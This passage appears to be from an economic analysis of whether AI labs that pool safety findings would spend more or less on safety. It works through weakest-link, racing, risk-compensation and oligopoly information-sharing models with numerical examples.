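If each lab could set e alone, the large one would choose 4.61 and the small one 3.00, the natural logarithms of their losses. If they share nothing, the large lab has no reason to go above 3.00, because the small lab would still be the weak point. Both spend 3.00, and the risk of an accident is 5 percent.

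They could also settle at a lower level. If each expected the other to spend 1, neither would gain by spending more. Varian considers the highest level the likely outcome because both labs prefer it. He also finds that they will reach it if one lab chooses first and the other sees its choice. Labs may also avoid the problem if a strong lab can partly make up for a weak one. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, find only one stable outcome in such cases.

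Now suppose that the labs share all their knowledge and that safety depends only on knowledge. Each lab's protection is then the sum of what both spend, so they are equally protected. The large lab raises its spending by more than half, to 4.61, the small lab stops spending, and the risk to both falls to 1 percent. The small lab is free-riding, but the large lab is still better off than when the small lab spent on safety too, because the large lab's expected loss and spending together fall from 8.00 to 5.61.

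Partial sharing can leave the large lab worse off than having no pool. If only half of each lab's work helps the other, the small lab still spends nothing, and the large lab has to spend 7.82 to give the small lab a protection of 3.91. The risk is 2 percent, but the large lab's total cost rises to 9.82. The large lab is better off than without a pool only if at least about 65 percent of its work helps the small lab. If less than a fifth does, it is no longer worthwhile for the large lab to provide all of the small lab's protection. At best, both labs then cut their spending equally and the risk stays at 5 percent.

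Even with full sharing, the large lab might try to leave the safety spending to the small one. If it disbanded its safety team before the small lab set its budget, the small lab would spend 3.00 and the risk would go back up to 5 percent. This would cost the large lab 5.00, less than the 5.61 it pays when it does all the safety work. Varian finds that when efforts add up, letting one lab choose first never makes the system safer and can make it less safe. The best way to avoid this is to have the lab with less to gain choose first.

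Varian treats the case where only the best effort counts as equivalent to the case where efforts add up, but in the first case the labs can't combine their spending. If the small lab spends 3.00 on one solution, the large lab can't add 1.61 to it. It would have to spend 4.61 on a better one, which would reduce its expected loss by only 4.00. The small lab can therefore end up paying for everything even if neither lab chooses first.

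### Work that each lab must do itself

Besides having safety knowledge, a lab has to test its own models, monitor its own users and employ people who respond when something goes wrong. It can learn how to do these things from a rival, but the rival's monitoring doesn't protect it.

Suppose half the cost of each unit of protection goes to research, which the labs can share completely, and half to local work, which they can't share at all. A lab's protection is twice its local work or twice the research available to it, whichever is lower. Without a pool, each lab still spends the same total, with 1.50 on research and 1.50 on local work.

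With a pool, the small lab gets its research free, so a unit of protection costs it half as much. It therefore aims for 3.69 units of protection instead of 3.00, and spends 1.84 on local work. The large lab pays for the research and its own local work, 3.69 in total. It would like more protection, but the small lab's local work now limits it. The risk is 2.5 percent, half the risk without a pool but well above the 1 percent the labs reached when knowledge alone was enough.

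If the small lab does less local work than this, the gain soon disappears:

| | Large lab's spending | Small lab's spending | Risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5% |
| Pool, knowledge is enough | 4.61 | 0 | 1% |
| Pool, half the cost is local | 3.69 | 1.84 | 2.5% |
| Same, small lab cuts local work | 3.69 | 1.00 | 13.5% |
| Same, small lab stops local work | 3.69 | 0 | 100% |

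If the small lab spends less than the break-even point of 1.50, both labs are in more danger than before they shared anything, however much research the large lab contributes. The large lab would then have reason to cut its spending too, since protection beyond the small lab's level gains it nothing.

The certainty of an accident is an artefact of the formula, and a small lab that understood its position wouldn't stop its local work. But it might count a finding as protection before anyone had put it into practice, or cut its monitoring team when money was short. A lab close to bankruptcy would also have little left to lose in an accident.

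A pool reduces risk less when more of the work is local. In this example, the risk with a pool is 5 percent multiplied by the local share of the cost, so a local share of four fifths gives a risk of 4 percent. If the local share is below one fifth, the risk stays at 1 percent, because the large lab doesn't want to pay for more research. Nobody has published the local share for frontier labs. Local work probably makes up a large part of the cost of monitoring misuse and a smaller part of the cost of inventing a new training method.

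After Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades their operators and collects good practices. Plant owners must join it to buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer, and its inspections affect their premiums. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, this is an unusually effective case of self-regulation, and the Frontier Model Forum is very far from matching it.

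The nuclear case also suggests that a shared loss may not be enough to make firms police each other. A 1975 change to US law required operators to help cover the excess costs of a major accident at any plant, but they would pay only after it happened. They set up the institute and the mutual insurer only after the Three Mile Island accident. Askell and colleagues add that the institute is generally considered more successful than Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's programme, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear programme and punish offenders.

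Liability law could also prevent a lab from neglecting its local work. Varian shows that when safety depends on the weakest member, making one lab compensate the other for any accident isn't generally enough, because a lab that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful. A negligence rule, under which a lab pays for the other's losses only if it fell short of a set standard of care, works better.

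In the example without sharing, the standard that minimises the two labs' combined costs is 4.09, which reduces the risk to 1.7 percent. The small lab would rather meet this standard than owe the large lab 100 after an accident, provided it could pay that much. A court would also have to establish how much care each lab had taken, which is easier if outside auditors have been checking all along.

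### AI safety as a global public good

A global public good, such as clean air, is something that people everywhere can use without leaving less for others, and that no one can keep others from using. Blomquist and colleagues examine whether AI safety is a global public good and find that some parts of it fit the definition better than others.

The public-good description mostly fits safety knowledge, because a method for detecting deceptive answers works no worse for the first lab after a tenth lab has adopted it. It doesn't fit computing power, research funding or specialised staff. A person who monitors one lab's model, for instance, can't monitor another's at the same time. The description therefore covers only the part of the example that the labs could pool.

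Even knowledge isn't a public good if only some labs can get it. It is then what economists call a club good, which all members can use freely but can keep from outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchange is an example. Exclusion matters most when overall safety depends on the lab with the weakest safeguards, since that lab may well be outside the club. A member's findings about weapons-related prompts do little to stop someone who can get the same answers from a company that never received those findings.

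Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling safety a global public good could weaken the responsibility of the few companies and governments that can do the most about it. This is a serious drawback where safety depends on local work, because each lab needs someone clearly responsible for doing that work.

Another of their concerns is that companies might invest less in safety research if others expected them to give away the results. This is less of a problem when one lab's accident harms all of them, because a lab that gives away its research also reduces the chance that a rival's mistake will hurt it. In the example where knowledge was enough, the large lab gave everything away and spent more than before.

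Finally, Blomquist and colleagues find that labs can fairly easily share monitoring tools, testing protocols and incident-response procedures without also sharing capabilities, but that this is harder with alignment research. A lab may therefore hesitate to share a better alignment method, even one that would make an accident at a rival less likely.

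## Whether labs spend the savings on speed

A lab that saves money on safety can spend the savings on building more capable models sooner, and it may feel free to do so because its models are now better protected. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation. An example is a cyclist who rides faster when wearing a helmet.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. A few years later, the systems that companies release are as dangerous as before, because the companies used the discovery to build more capable systems at the old level of risk. Helmets and seatbelts usually keep most of their safety benefit, but competition between companies can eliminate the benefit of a safety discovery entirely.

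### The limit on performance

The puzzle comes from a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors, in which a company can increase performance by accepting more risk. The safety gain from a discovery depends on whether the company has room to increase performance.

In an example with invented numbers, a lab's risk of disaster is 0.1 percent for each unit of performance, and nobody can build a system with performance above 80. Competition pushes the lab to accept a 5 percent risk, so it chooses a performance of 50. If a pool cuts the risk per unit by a quarter, the lab raises performance to 66.7 and is back at 5 percent. If the pool halves the risk per unit, the lab would like to raise performance to 100 but has to stop at 80, so its risk falls to 4 percent.

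A reckless lab would have been at 80 from the start, with a risk of 8 percent. The smaller improvement would cut its risk to 6 percent, because it has no more performance to gain. Modeling Cooperation therefore suggests that safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, since companies that already hold back can respond to a small improvement by holding back less.

In the model, a safety improvement can even raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions about the improvement and how performance determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

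### How labs divide their spending

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a version of the trade-off in which labs pay for both safety and performance. A lab spends x on safety and w on performance. Its performance, p, and its safety level, z, are

p = Bw^β

z = Ax^α / p^φ

Here A is the productivity of safety work, B is the productivity of performance work, and α and β measure how strongly each responds to more spending. The size of the trade-off is φ. A more capable model is harder to make safe if φ is positive and easier if φ is negative.

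The chance that a lab does not cause a disaster is z/(1 + z). With two labs, the chance S that neither causes one is the product of their two chances. The first lab wins the race with probability q₁ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂). If the prize is worth 1 and a disaster costs each lab d, the first lab maximises

Sq₁ − (1 − S)d − x₁ − w₁

Jensen and colleagues leave the sharing of research insights to future work, but their model can easily represent a pool of shared safety research as a rise in A, because each dollar of safety spending achieves more when a lab can build on its rivals' findings.

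Suppose there are two identical labs, the prize is $10 billion, and a disaster would cost each lab $10 billion. Let α and β be one half and φ be 1, and let A be the value at which each lab has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. A pool then doubles A for both labs.

| | Safety spending per lab | Performance spending per lab | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pool | $608 million | $405 million | 19.0% |
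| A doubles, spending unchanged | $608 million | $405 million | 10.2% |
| A doubles, labs adjust spending | $466 million | $610 million | 13.9% |
| Labs wrongly believe A has doubled | $466 million | $610 million | 25.1% |

Each lab cuts its safety spending by 23 percent and raises its performance spending by about half. The labs are still safer than before, but they lose about 42 percent of the risk reduction they would have had at their old budgets.

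Not all of that loss comes from speed. If φ were zero, so that performance had no effect on safety, the labs would cut safety spending by 32 percent and raise performance spending by only 8 percent. The chance of a disaster would fall from 19 to 12.2 percent. The trade-off therefore makes the cut in safety spending smaller but the remaining risk larger. A lab that builds a more capable model needs more safety work, so its safety budget can shrink fairly little even when much of the benefit of sharing disappears.

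With identical labs and these square-root returns, a higher A always reduces the risk. It lowers safety spending when each lab's own chance of causing a disaster is below one third and raises spending when that chance is above one third. The increase fits the earlier finding that sharing can increase spending on dangers that labs do little about.

The last row of the table may be the most worrying. Jensen and colleagues allow labs to have different beliefs about A, and describe a lab as less safety-conscious if it thinks safety is cheap. If joining a pool only convinced labs that safety had become easier, they would move as much money into performance as if it really had, with no safety gain to offset the shift.

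A pool also differs from cheaper computing power, which lowers the cost of both safety and performance. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely when φ is greater than α/β, because performance then grows faster than labs can make it safe. They got this and their other results by solving the model at many parameter values, so they describe the results as robust observations rather than mathematical proofs.

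### Safety findings that improve capability

Some safety findings also make performance work more productive. For example, a monitor that reliably caught sabotage would let a lab leave more of its research to AI agents. In the trade-off model, such a finding raises B as well as A.

If both labs receive the finding, the rise in B gives neither an advantage in the race, but it makes their models more capable and so harder to protect. The finding reduces risk only if it multiplies A by more than it multiplies B^φ. When φ is 1, a finding that doubles both A and B has no effect on safety or on either lab's spending. One that doubles A and raises B by 50 percent works like a finding that raises A by a third. In the example, the chance of a disaster would fall to 16.8 percent, compared with 13.9 percent for a finding that only helped safety.

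Modeling Cooperation note that a lab at the limit on performance can't respond to better safety by building something more capable, unless the same research also raises the limit. In that case, even a reckless lab would show some risk compensation, though probably less than a lab that was holding back.

These effects make it harder for a regulator to decide how much safety work to require. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing how a lab splits its computing power before it knows how well safety research works, unless safety research also advances capability. In that case, the same split can lead to much faster development than the regulator expected.

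Sharing a jailbreak report probably has little effect on B, because the report describes a flaw that each lab has to fix. Sharing a training method is more likely to raise B. The Frontier Model Forum's rule against using shared information to improve a competing product addresses deliberate misuse, but if a training method also makes models more capable, a lab can't easily use it without getting that gain.

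### What labs know about each other

Most models of AI races don't include safety research. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, assumes that each team gets a random level of capability and then chooses how careful to be. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* recounts that each team can rationally cut its safety to win, even when this creates a high risk of a disaster in which nobody wins.

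Suppose two teams have capabilities drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and each considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose a safety level of one half. If both teams know both capabilities, the team that is behind chooses no safety, and the leader chooses only as much as it can without losing its lead, which is one third on average. Knowing the capabilities raises the average chance of a disaster from 50 to 67 percent.

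This model doesn't include sharing safety knowledge, and teams give up one unit of performance for each unit of safety. If a pool of shared safety knowledge reduced that loss by a quarter, the average chance of a disaster would fall to 33 percent without information and 56 percent with it. The teams would put the whole gain into safety. They would give up as much performance as before, unless they were already perfectly safe, because the model doesn't let them turn the savings into more capability. The result depends heavily on that restriction, which real labs don't face because they can spend money on capability.

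A pool may also reveal which lab is ahead, for instance when one reports a dangerous new capability. Such a report could prompt a rival to accelerate, but later models suggest that openness about capabilities often helps. According to Jensen and colleagues, the model in Emery, Park and Trager (2022), *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, implies that making capabilities public reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees winning. *Information in Risky Technology Races* adds that public knowledge seems useful at least in the early, uncertain stages, but warns against relying too much on any single model.

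A pool of shared safety knowledge could also narrow the gap between labs if the weaker ones learn more from it, but it is unclear whether this would make them more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race in which unsafe moves brought higher pay and faster progress but also raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Falling behind drove players to choose unsafe moves, which suggests that helping weaker labs keep up could reduce the pressure on them to take risks.

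But closing the gap also threatens the leader. Jensen and colleagues find that when the trade-off is strong, two closely matched labs both cut corners, and that it is better to subsidise the lab that is more productive at performance work. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study states instead of companies and find that a weaker state often refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Pure safety findings should close the gap less than capability findings do, so a pool of warnings probably changes the labs' order in the race very little.

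### More firms and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

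They also identify a critical number of firms. Below that number, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, but above it, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

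A pool of safety knowledge that saves each lab money resembles an increase in the lab's resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report no result on sharing such knowledge, but in their analysis, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, and seem to make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. The comparison is only approximate, because a pool also makes the remaining safety spending more effective. Still, it gives a reason to expect a small group of labs to use the savings more safely than a crowded industry would.

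According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to more safety and slower development should lead its rivals to slow down too. A pool could support such a commitment if members could see each other's safety work, but sharing findings doesn't require a lab to spend anything on safety.

### Development at the speed of safety

Some industry leaders have called for pacing, which means slowing capability development to give safety research time to catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-maximising firms would do this voluntarily. In their model, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed, g, and there is no risk until the more capable firm gets ahead of it.

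With capabilities A₁ and A₂, the first firm earns profits at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

so it gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's. Suppose that getting ahead of the threshold creates a constant risk, λ, of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Racing is the only stable outcome of the two if λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β), and pacing is the only one if λ is greater than (1 − g)α. Between these values, both are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

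The firms in this model don't pay for safety or share findings, but g would rise if a pool made safety research advance faster. With α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.4, the firms race when g is 0.5, could either race or pace when it is 0.7, and pace when it is 0.85. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because the firms give up less growth by staying within the threshold.

Firms that pace develop at speed g, so raising g from 0.7 to 0.85 makes their AI advance about 21 percent faster. They convert the entire improvement in safety research into speed and still face no risk. Using the savings to develop faster is therefore dangerous here only if capability gets ahead of safety.

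However, faster safety research doesn't always end a race. If risk grows steadily with the distance from the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop. The model also assumes that the threshold moves by itself, which excludes free-riding. If sharing led labs to cut their safety budgets, g might rise by less than expected or even fall.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. A pool in which labs promptly reported dangerous capabilities could let rivals respond sooner, even if it added nothing to safety research.

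### Shared danger and the White House accord

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, another paper by Gan, estimates how much of a safety improvement competing labs would give up by moving faster. It follows three labs as they advance from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, and a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

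Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. It uses 5 percent for safety research, and the rest goes to customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces all later danger, so a lab that slows down arrives with more protection. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger, added up over the whole period, by at least

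Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, this is 8.3 percent. A common rule that slowed all the labs together would be worthwhile for them at just 0.25 percent, because none would lose ground to the others.

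Gan doesn't model a pool of safety findings, but varies how much protection each month of safety research produces, which is what a pool would change:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep their old speed | Share of computing power for capability research | Risk after labs change speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (starting point) | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
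| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Labs speed up because, with the extra safety knowledge, another month of delay reduces risk by less. Speeding up cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety improvement, but total risk still falls in every case. The 75 percent starting risk is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the productivity of safety research is equally uncertain. The table is therefore better evidence that speeding up might cancel a moderate part of the gain than of how dangerous AI will be.

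Less productive safety research can also lead to a faster race. At three quarters of the starting productivity, the labs use 95 percent of their computing power for capability research and the risk rises to 89 percent. They race because waiting would produce too little safety to justify falling behind. A pool that prevented such a decline in productivity could slow the labs down.

The White House accord of September 2026 requires internal controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from getting ahead. In Gan's model, if the accord led every lab to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, the labs would use all of the remaining 75 percent for capability research. The risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, or to 4.1 percent if the labs also followed a common rule on speed.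 The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work. It also leaves out income from customers, which would discourage real labs from moving all their computing power into research.

Sharing capability findings has a very different effect in the same model. If all labs published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. A safety finding that also improves capability may therefore worsen the race less if every lab receives it at once than if one lab keeps it private. In practice, labs would publish with delays and still do some research in private. Foreign rivals would also benefit from the published findings.

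Labs could also make sharing conditional on restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a leader that shares some discoveries with a weaker rival if the rival gives up the most dangerous research. They compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries receive help with civilian nuclear power in return for not seeking nuclear weapons. The leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise, because the rival learns enough that it could rejoin the race. Stafford and Trager don't model safety spending, but they suggest that a rival's withdrawal would reduce the pressure to cut corners. Existing pools of safety findings don't require labs to give up dangerous research.

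### What fixed safety standards prevent

In most of these models, labs can move faster whenever they like. Modeling Cooperation identifies the lack of regulation as one reason risk compensation may be worse for new technologies. A lab that must meet a fixed safety standard can't turn all its savings into speed.

In the two-lab example, suppose each lab has to keep spending $608 million on safety after the pool doubles the productivity of safety work. Each lab would still raise performance spending from $405 million to about $657 million, because better protection makes a more capable model less dangerous. The chance of a disaster would be 12.8 percent, compared with 13.9 percent if the labs could also cut safety spending and 10.2 percent if they changed neither kind of spending. The requirement therefore prevents less than a third of the increase in risk that the labs' spending changes would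 cause. Gan's racing labs also speed up when their share for safety is fixed, by taking computing power away from customers.

Under a limit on risk, a lab couldn't skip the protection it needs in order to move faster, however much its rivals shared. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe. Without any new safety knowledge, a lab's risk would reach about 57 times the cap by the end of the development period. Even if the lab used all its computing power for safety research, it would need at least 17.2 months to build enough protection.

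But a pool that made safety research 25 percent more productive would shorten the minimum to about 13.8 months. A lab that the cap had been holding back could then advance sooner at the same monthly risk. It could use almost all of the improvement to move faster, although its total risk may still fall because it would be exposed for fewer months. The cap prevents the improvement from raising the lab's monthly risk, but it doesn't require the lab to use the improvement for extra safety.

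More productive safety research could also make the cap practical. Gan limits development to 30 months, since a longer delay might let a rival overtake the lab. If safety research were only half as productive as assumed, building enough protection would take at least 34.4 months, and the lab would have to break either the cap or the deadline. A 25 percent improvement from that level would reduce the minimum to 27.5 months. The lab might then be able to meet both limits, although it would also need computing power for development.

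Rules that fix how a lab divides all its computing power keep more of the improvement for safety. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which at least 70 percent goes to customers and 25 percent to published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Under a fixed division, better safety research lowers the risk without changing development dates, unless that research also advances capability and so speeds up development.

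Labs could also evade such rules. It is harder for a regulator to tell safety research from capability research than to tell whether computing power serves customers or trains models. A lab that labelled a dual-purpose training project as safety work could meet the requirement and still spend part of its safety budget on speed.

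## Whether labs put their findings into the pool

Most of the models so far treat the sharing rate as fixed, but the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is voluntary. A member that finds a new jailbreak can report all of it, part of it or none of it. The pool can change what labs spend on safety only if they contribute to it. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when competitors share what they know, starting with market information and later turning to computer security.

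### Sharing information about demand and costs

In the classic models, firms are uncertain about demand or each other's costs, and each will receive some private information. They decide whether to share it before they learn what it is, so the decision reveals nothing about it. They then compete by choosing either how much to produce or what price to charge.

*Fulfilled Expectations Cournot Duopoly with Information Acquisition and Release* (Novshek and Sonnenschein, 1982) studied two firms that compete on quantity when demand is uncertain. According to *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing* (Clarke, 1983), its main result was that firms are indifferent to pooling everything they know. Clarke found that this holds only if the firms' information is perfect or worthless. Otherwise, firms that sell the same product never all want to pool their information unless they also plan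 to collude. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) likewise found that sharing nothing is the only equilibrium.

Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, found that firms with competing products do best to share information about demand if they compete on price and to conceal it if they compete on quantity. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, found the opposite for private information about a firm's own costs, which firms do best to conceal if they compete on price and to share if they compete on quantity.

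An example with invented numbers shows all four cases. One firm learns the true state of demand or its own cost, while its rival knows only the average.

| Private information | Firms compete on | Average profit if it conceals | Average profit if it shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Quantity | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Demand | Price | 68.0 | 71.1 |
| Own cost | Quantity | 17.0 | 17.8 |
| Own cost | Price | 26.0 | 25.9 |

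(Under quantity competition, the price is *a* minus total output. Under price competition, a firm sells *a* minus its own price plus half its rival's. In the demand rows, *a* is 8 or 16 and production is free. In the cost rows, the firm's unit cost is 1 or 5, its rival's is 3, and *a* is 15 for quantity competition and 9 for price competition.)

Whether sharing helps a firm depends on how its rival reacts. A rival that learns demand is strong will either produce more, which hurts the firm just when it has the most to sell, or raise its price, which helps the firm. A rival that learns the firm has low costs will either produce less to avoid a glut, which helps the firm, or cut its price, which hurts it.

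Raith (1993), in *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly*, combined most of these results into one theory. Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, explain the theory with two principles. First, a firm gains when rivals know more about the firm's own profits. Second, when rivals learn more about their own profits, the firm gains if their choices tend to move in the same direction as its own, as prices do, and loses if they move in opposite directions, as quantities do. Gal-Or found that firms conceal information when they compete on price and have private costs. The first principle doesn't cover this case because Raith's profit formula has no term in which a firm's cost multiplies its rival's price.

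Whether a firm shares information also depends on whether it must give information to get it. When firms compete on quantity and demand is uncertain, no firm would volunteer what it knows, but all may gain from a pool that admits only contributors. With *n* firms, this pool is profitable if a rival's extra unit of output lowers a firm's price by less than 2/(n + 1) times as much as an extra unit of its own. The limit is 0.67 for two firms and 0.29 for six, so a larger pool is profitable only if the products are less alike. For cost information, Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, found that an industry-wide exchange is the only arrangement in which no group of firms could do better by leaving.

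A small group of firms that share information can also be stable. In one of Currarini and Feri's examples, three of four firms share what they know about demand. They exclude the fourth, which would like to join, because they can already infer enough of what it knows from their own information. Currarini and Feri add that there is little evidence from real markets, partly because such sharing is often illegal and so hard to observe.

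Safety findings fit these models only in part. A report about a hostile group probing every lab resembles information about demand, because it gives a rival information about the rival's own situation. A report about a weakness in one lab's model is closer to information about that lab's costs. The classic models also assume that firms already have the information, whereas a lab has to pay for safety research that its rivals can then free-ride on. Gordon and colleagues point out that the literature on trade associations mostly ignores this problem. As in the models, though, a lab's willingness to share depends on what its rival will do with the finding.

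### Whether labs would report honestly

The classic models usually assume that a firm that agrees to share tells the truth, or that someone can check. Gordon and colleagues describe an exception, a 1993 model by Ziv in which firms compete on quantity and report their own costs. Each firm wants to understate its cost so that its rival will leave it more of the market. In the example above, a firm with a cost of 5 earns 7.1 if it tells the truth and 11.1 if its rival believes the cost is 1. Ziv's solution is to charge firms more for reporting lower costs, so that only a firm with truly low costs finds it worth paying. The charge can go to the other members, but in some cases keeping firms honest still costs more than the benefit of sharing.

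A lab would find it hard to lie about a jailbreak, since the recipient can try it, but much easier to leave something out. In a laboratory experiment by Jansen and Pollak (2015), people playing competing firms often disclosed information selectively to influence their rivals' actions.

If everyone knows that a firm has verifiable information about its costs, a firm with low costs will reveal them, and rivals will assume that a silent firm has high costs. Currarini and Feri note that this reasoning can fail when rivals aren't sure the firm has any information. Labs often face this uncertainty about each other, because a lab that reports no dangerous capability may have found none, may not have looked, or may be hiding one.

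### Why a lab might refuse to share

In Gordon and colleagues' model of security budgets, a lab has a reason to withhold findings even if disclosure costs nothing and the labs don't compete for customers. The two labs first choose their sharing rates, then set their budgets after seeing both rates.

Suppose that the labs' work is interchangeable and that each would spend 100 on its own. Each makes up whatever it doesn't get from the other, so x₁ = 100 − θ₂x₂ and x₂ = 100 − θ₁x₁, where θ₁ is the share of its work that the first lab passes on and θ₂ is the share that the second passes on. Solving the two equations gives

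x₁ = 100(1 − θ₂)/(1 − θ₁θ₂)

x₂ = 100(1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₁θ₂)

If the second lab shares half its work, the first lab's choice has these effects:

| First lab's sharing rate | First lab's spending | Second lab's spending | First lab's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The more the first lab shares, the less the second needs to spend, and the fewer findings the second has to pass back. Full sharing doubles the first lab's spending and leaves it no safer. The first lab therefore does best by sharing nothing, and so does the second if the first is sharing. If neither shares, each spends 100, although each could get the same protection for 66.7 if both shared half their findings.

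The same reasoning works when the labs' findings are not perfectly interchangeable. The first lab's total cost is again its expected loss plus its budget, C₁ = P(x₁, y₁)L + x₁, where y₁ = θ₂x₂ is what it receives. If it shares slightly more, its cost changes at the rate

dC₁/dθ₁ = L × ∂P/∂y₁ × θ₂ × dx₂/dθ₁

The change in its own budget drops out because it has already chosen the best budget, where a small change makes no difference to total cost. Receiving more findings lowers the risk, so ∂P/∂y₁ is negative. The second lab spends less when it receives more, so dx₂/dθ₁ is negative too. Their product is positive, which means that sharing raises the lab's cost. (The paper prints this derivative as less than zero, but its spending equations and its own explanation both imply a rise.)

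Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only equilibrium is for neither lab to share, but one-way sharing is also stable. If the second lab shares nothing, θ₂ is zero and the first lab loses nothing by sharing, because it had nothing to receive. A small benefit, such as a better reputation among researchers, or a small drawback would therefore decide whether a lab publishes for rivals that give nothing back.

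The result also depends on timing, because the first lab loses only when the second sees how much it will receive and then cuts its own budget. If both labs have already set their budgets for the year, sharing a jailbreak found in June does not hurt the finder in this model. The loss returns if rivals come to expect such reports and plan their next budgets around them.

The refusal result also reverses if a lab's findings make its rival spend more. Then dx₂/dθ₁ is positive, and sharing lowers the lab's cost as long as the rival shares something back. Ding, whose model is described below, cites a 2025 study by August and colleagues on shared signals about cyber threats. In that study, the signals can lead rivals that had thought an attack unlikely to invest more in resilience. A lab would also be more willing to share if an accident at its rival would hurt the lab too, and less willing if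 it could win the rival's customers after a breach.

### Making members pay for each other's losses

Gordon and colleagues' remedy for low spending, in which the pool charges each firm for its rival's actual losses and pays it a fixed sum, would also encourage sharing. The first lab would then minimise

P₁L₁ + x₁ + P₂L₂ − F

where P₁ and P₂ are the two labs' breach probabilities, L₁ and L₂ are their losses, and F is the fixed payment. The lab can't change F, but it can lower P₂ by sharing its findings.

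Suppose again that a failure costs a lab $10.2 billion and has a probability of 1/(1 + z), where z is the lab's safety level in millions of dollars. With full sharing, the two labs do best together by spending $70.9 million each, which leaves each with a 0.7 percent chance of failure. The pool would pay each lab $71.4 million, which equals its rival's expected loss under this plan. It would also charge each lab $10.2 billion if its rival had a failure. If one lab stopped sharing and both budgets stayed the same, its rival's risk would double, and the lab's own expected charge would rise by about $70 million.

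The charge goes to the pool, not to the lab that has the failure, so that lab still bears its own loss and keeps its incentive to be careful. If everyone follows the plan, the pool's payments and charges balance on average.

A lab might not be able to pay $10.2 billion for another lab's accident. With five labs, the other four would each owe that sum at once. Labs would also have reason to dispute whether a rival's loss was real and how large it was. Gordon and colleagues mention simpler alternatives, such as subsidies for members that share more, but warn that a badly designed incentive could encourage breaches.

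Labs can also reward sharing by continuing to share with each other. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, treat disclosure as a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by concealing its information, no matter what the others do, but all do better if everyone discloses. They assume that the losses from disclosure, such as staff time and damage to a firm's reputation, outweigh any trust the firm gains from customers. This is the opposite of Gal-Or and Ghose's assumption.

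Suppose there are six labs, and each lab's disclosures add 1 to every other lab's payoff and subtract 2 from its own. If all six disclose, each gains 5 − 2 = 3 per period. If one lab conceals and the others respond by ending the exchange for good, that lab gets 5 for one period and nothing afterwards. Disclosure is then worthwhile if a lab values the next period's gains at 40 percent or more of this period's.

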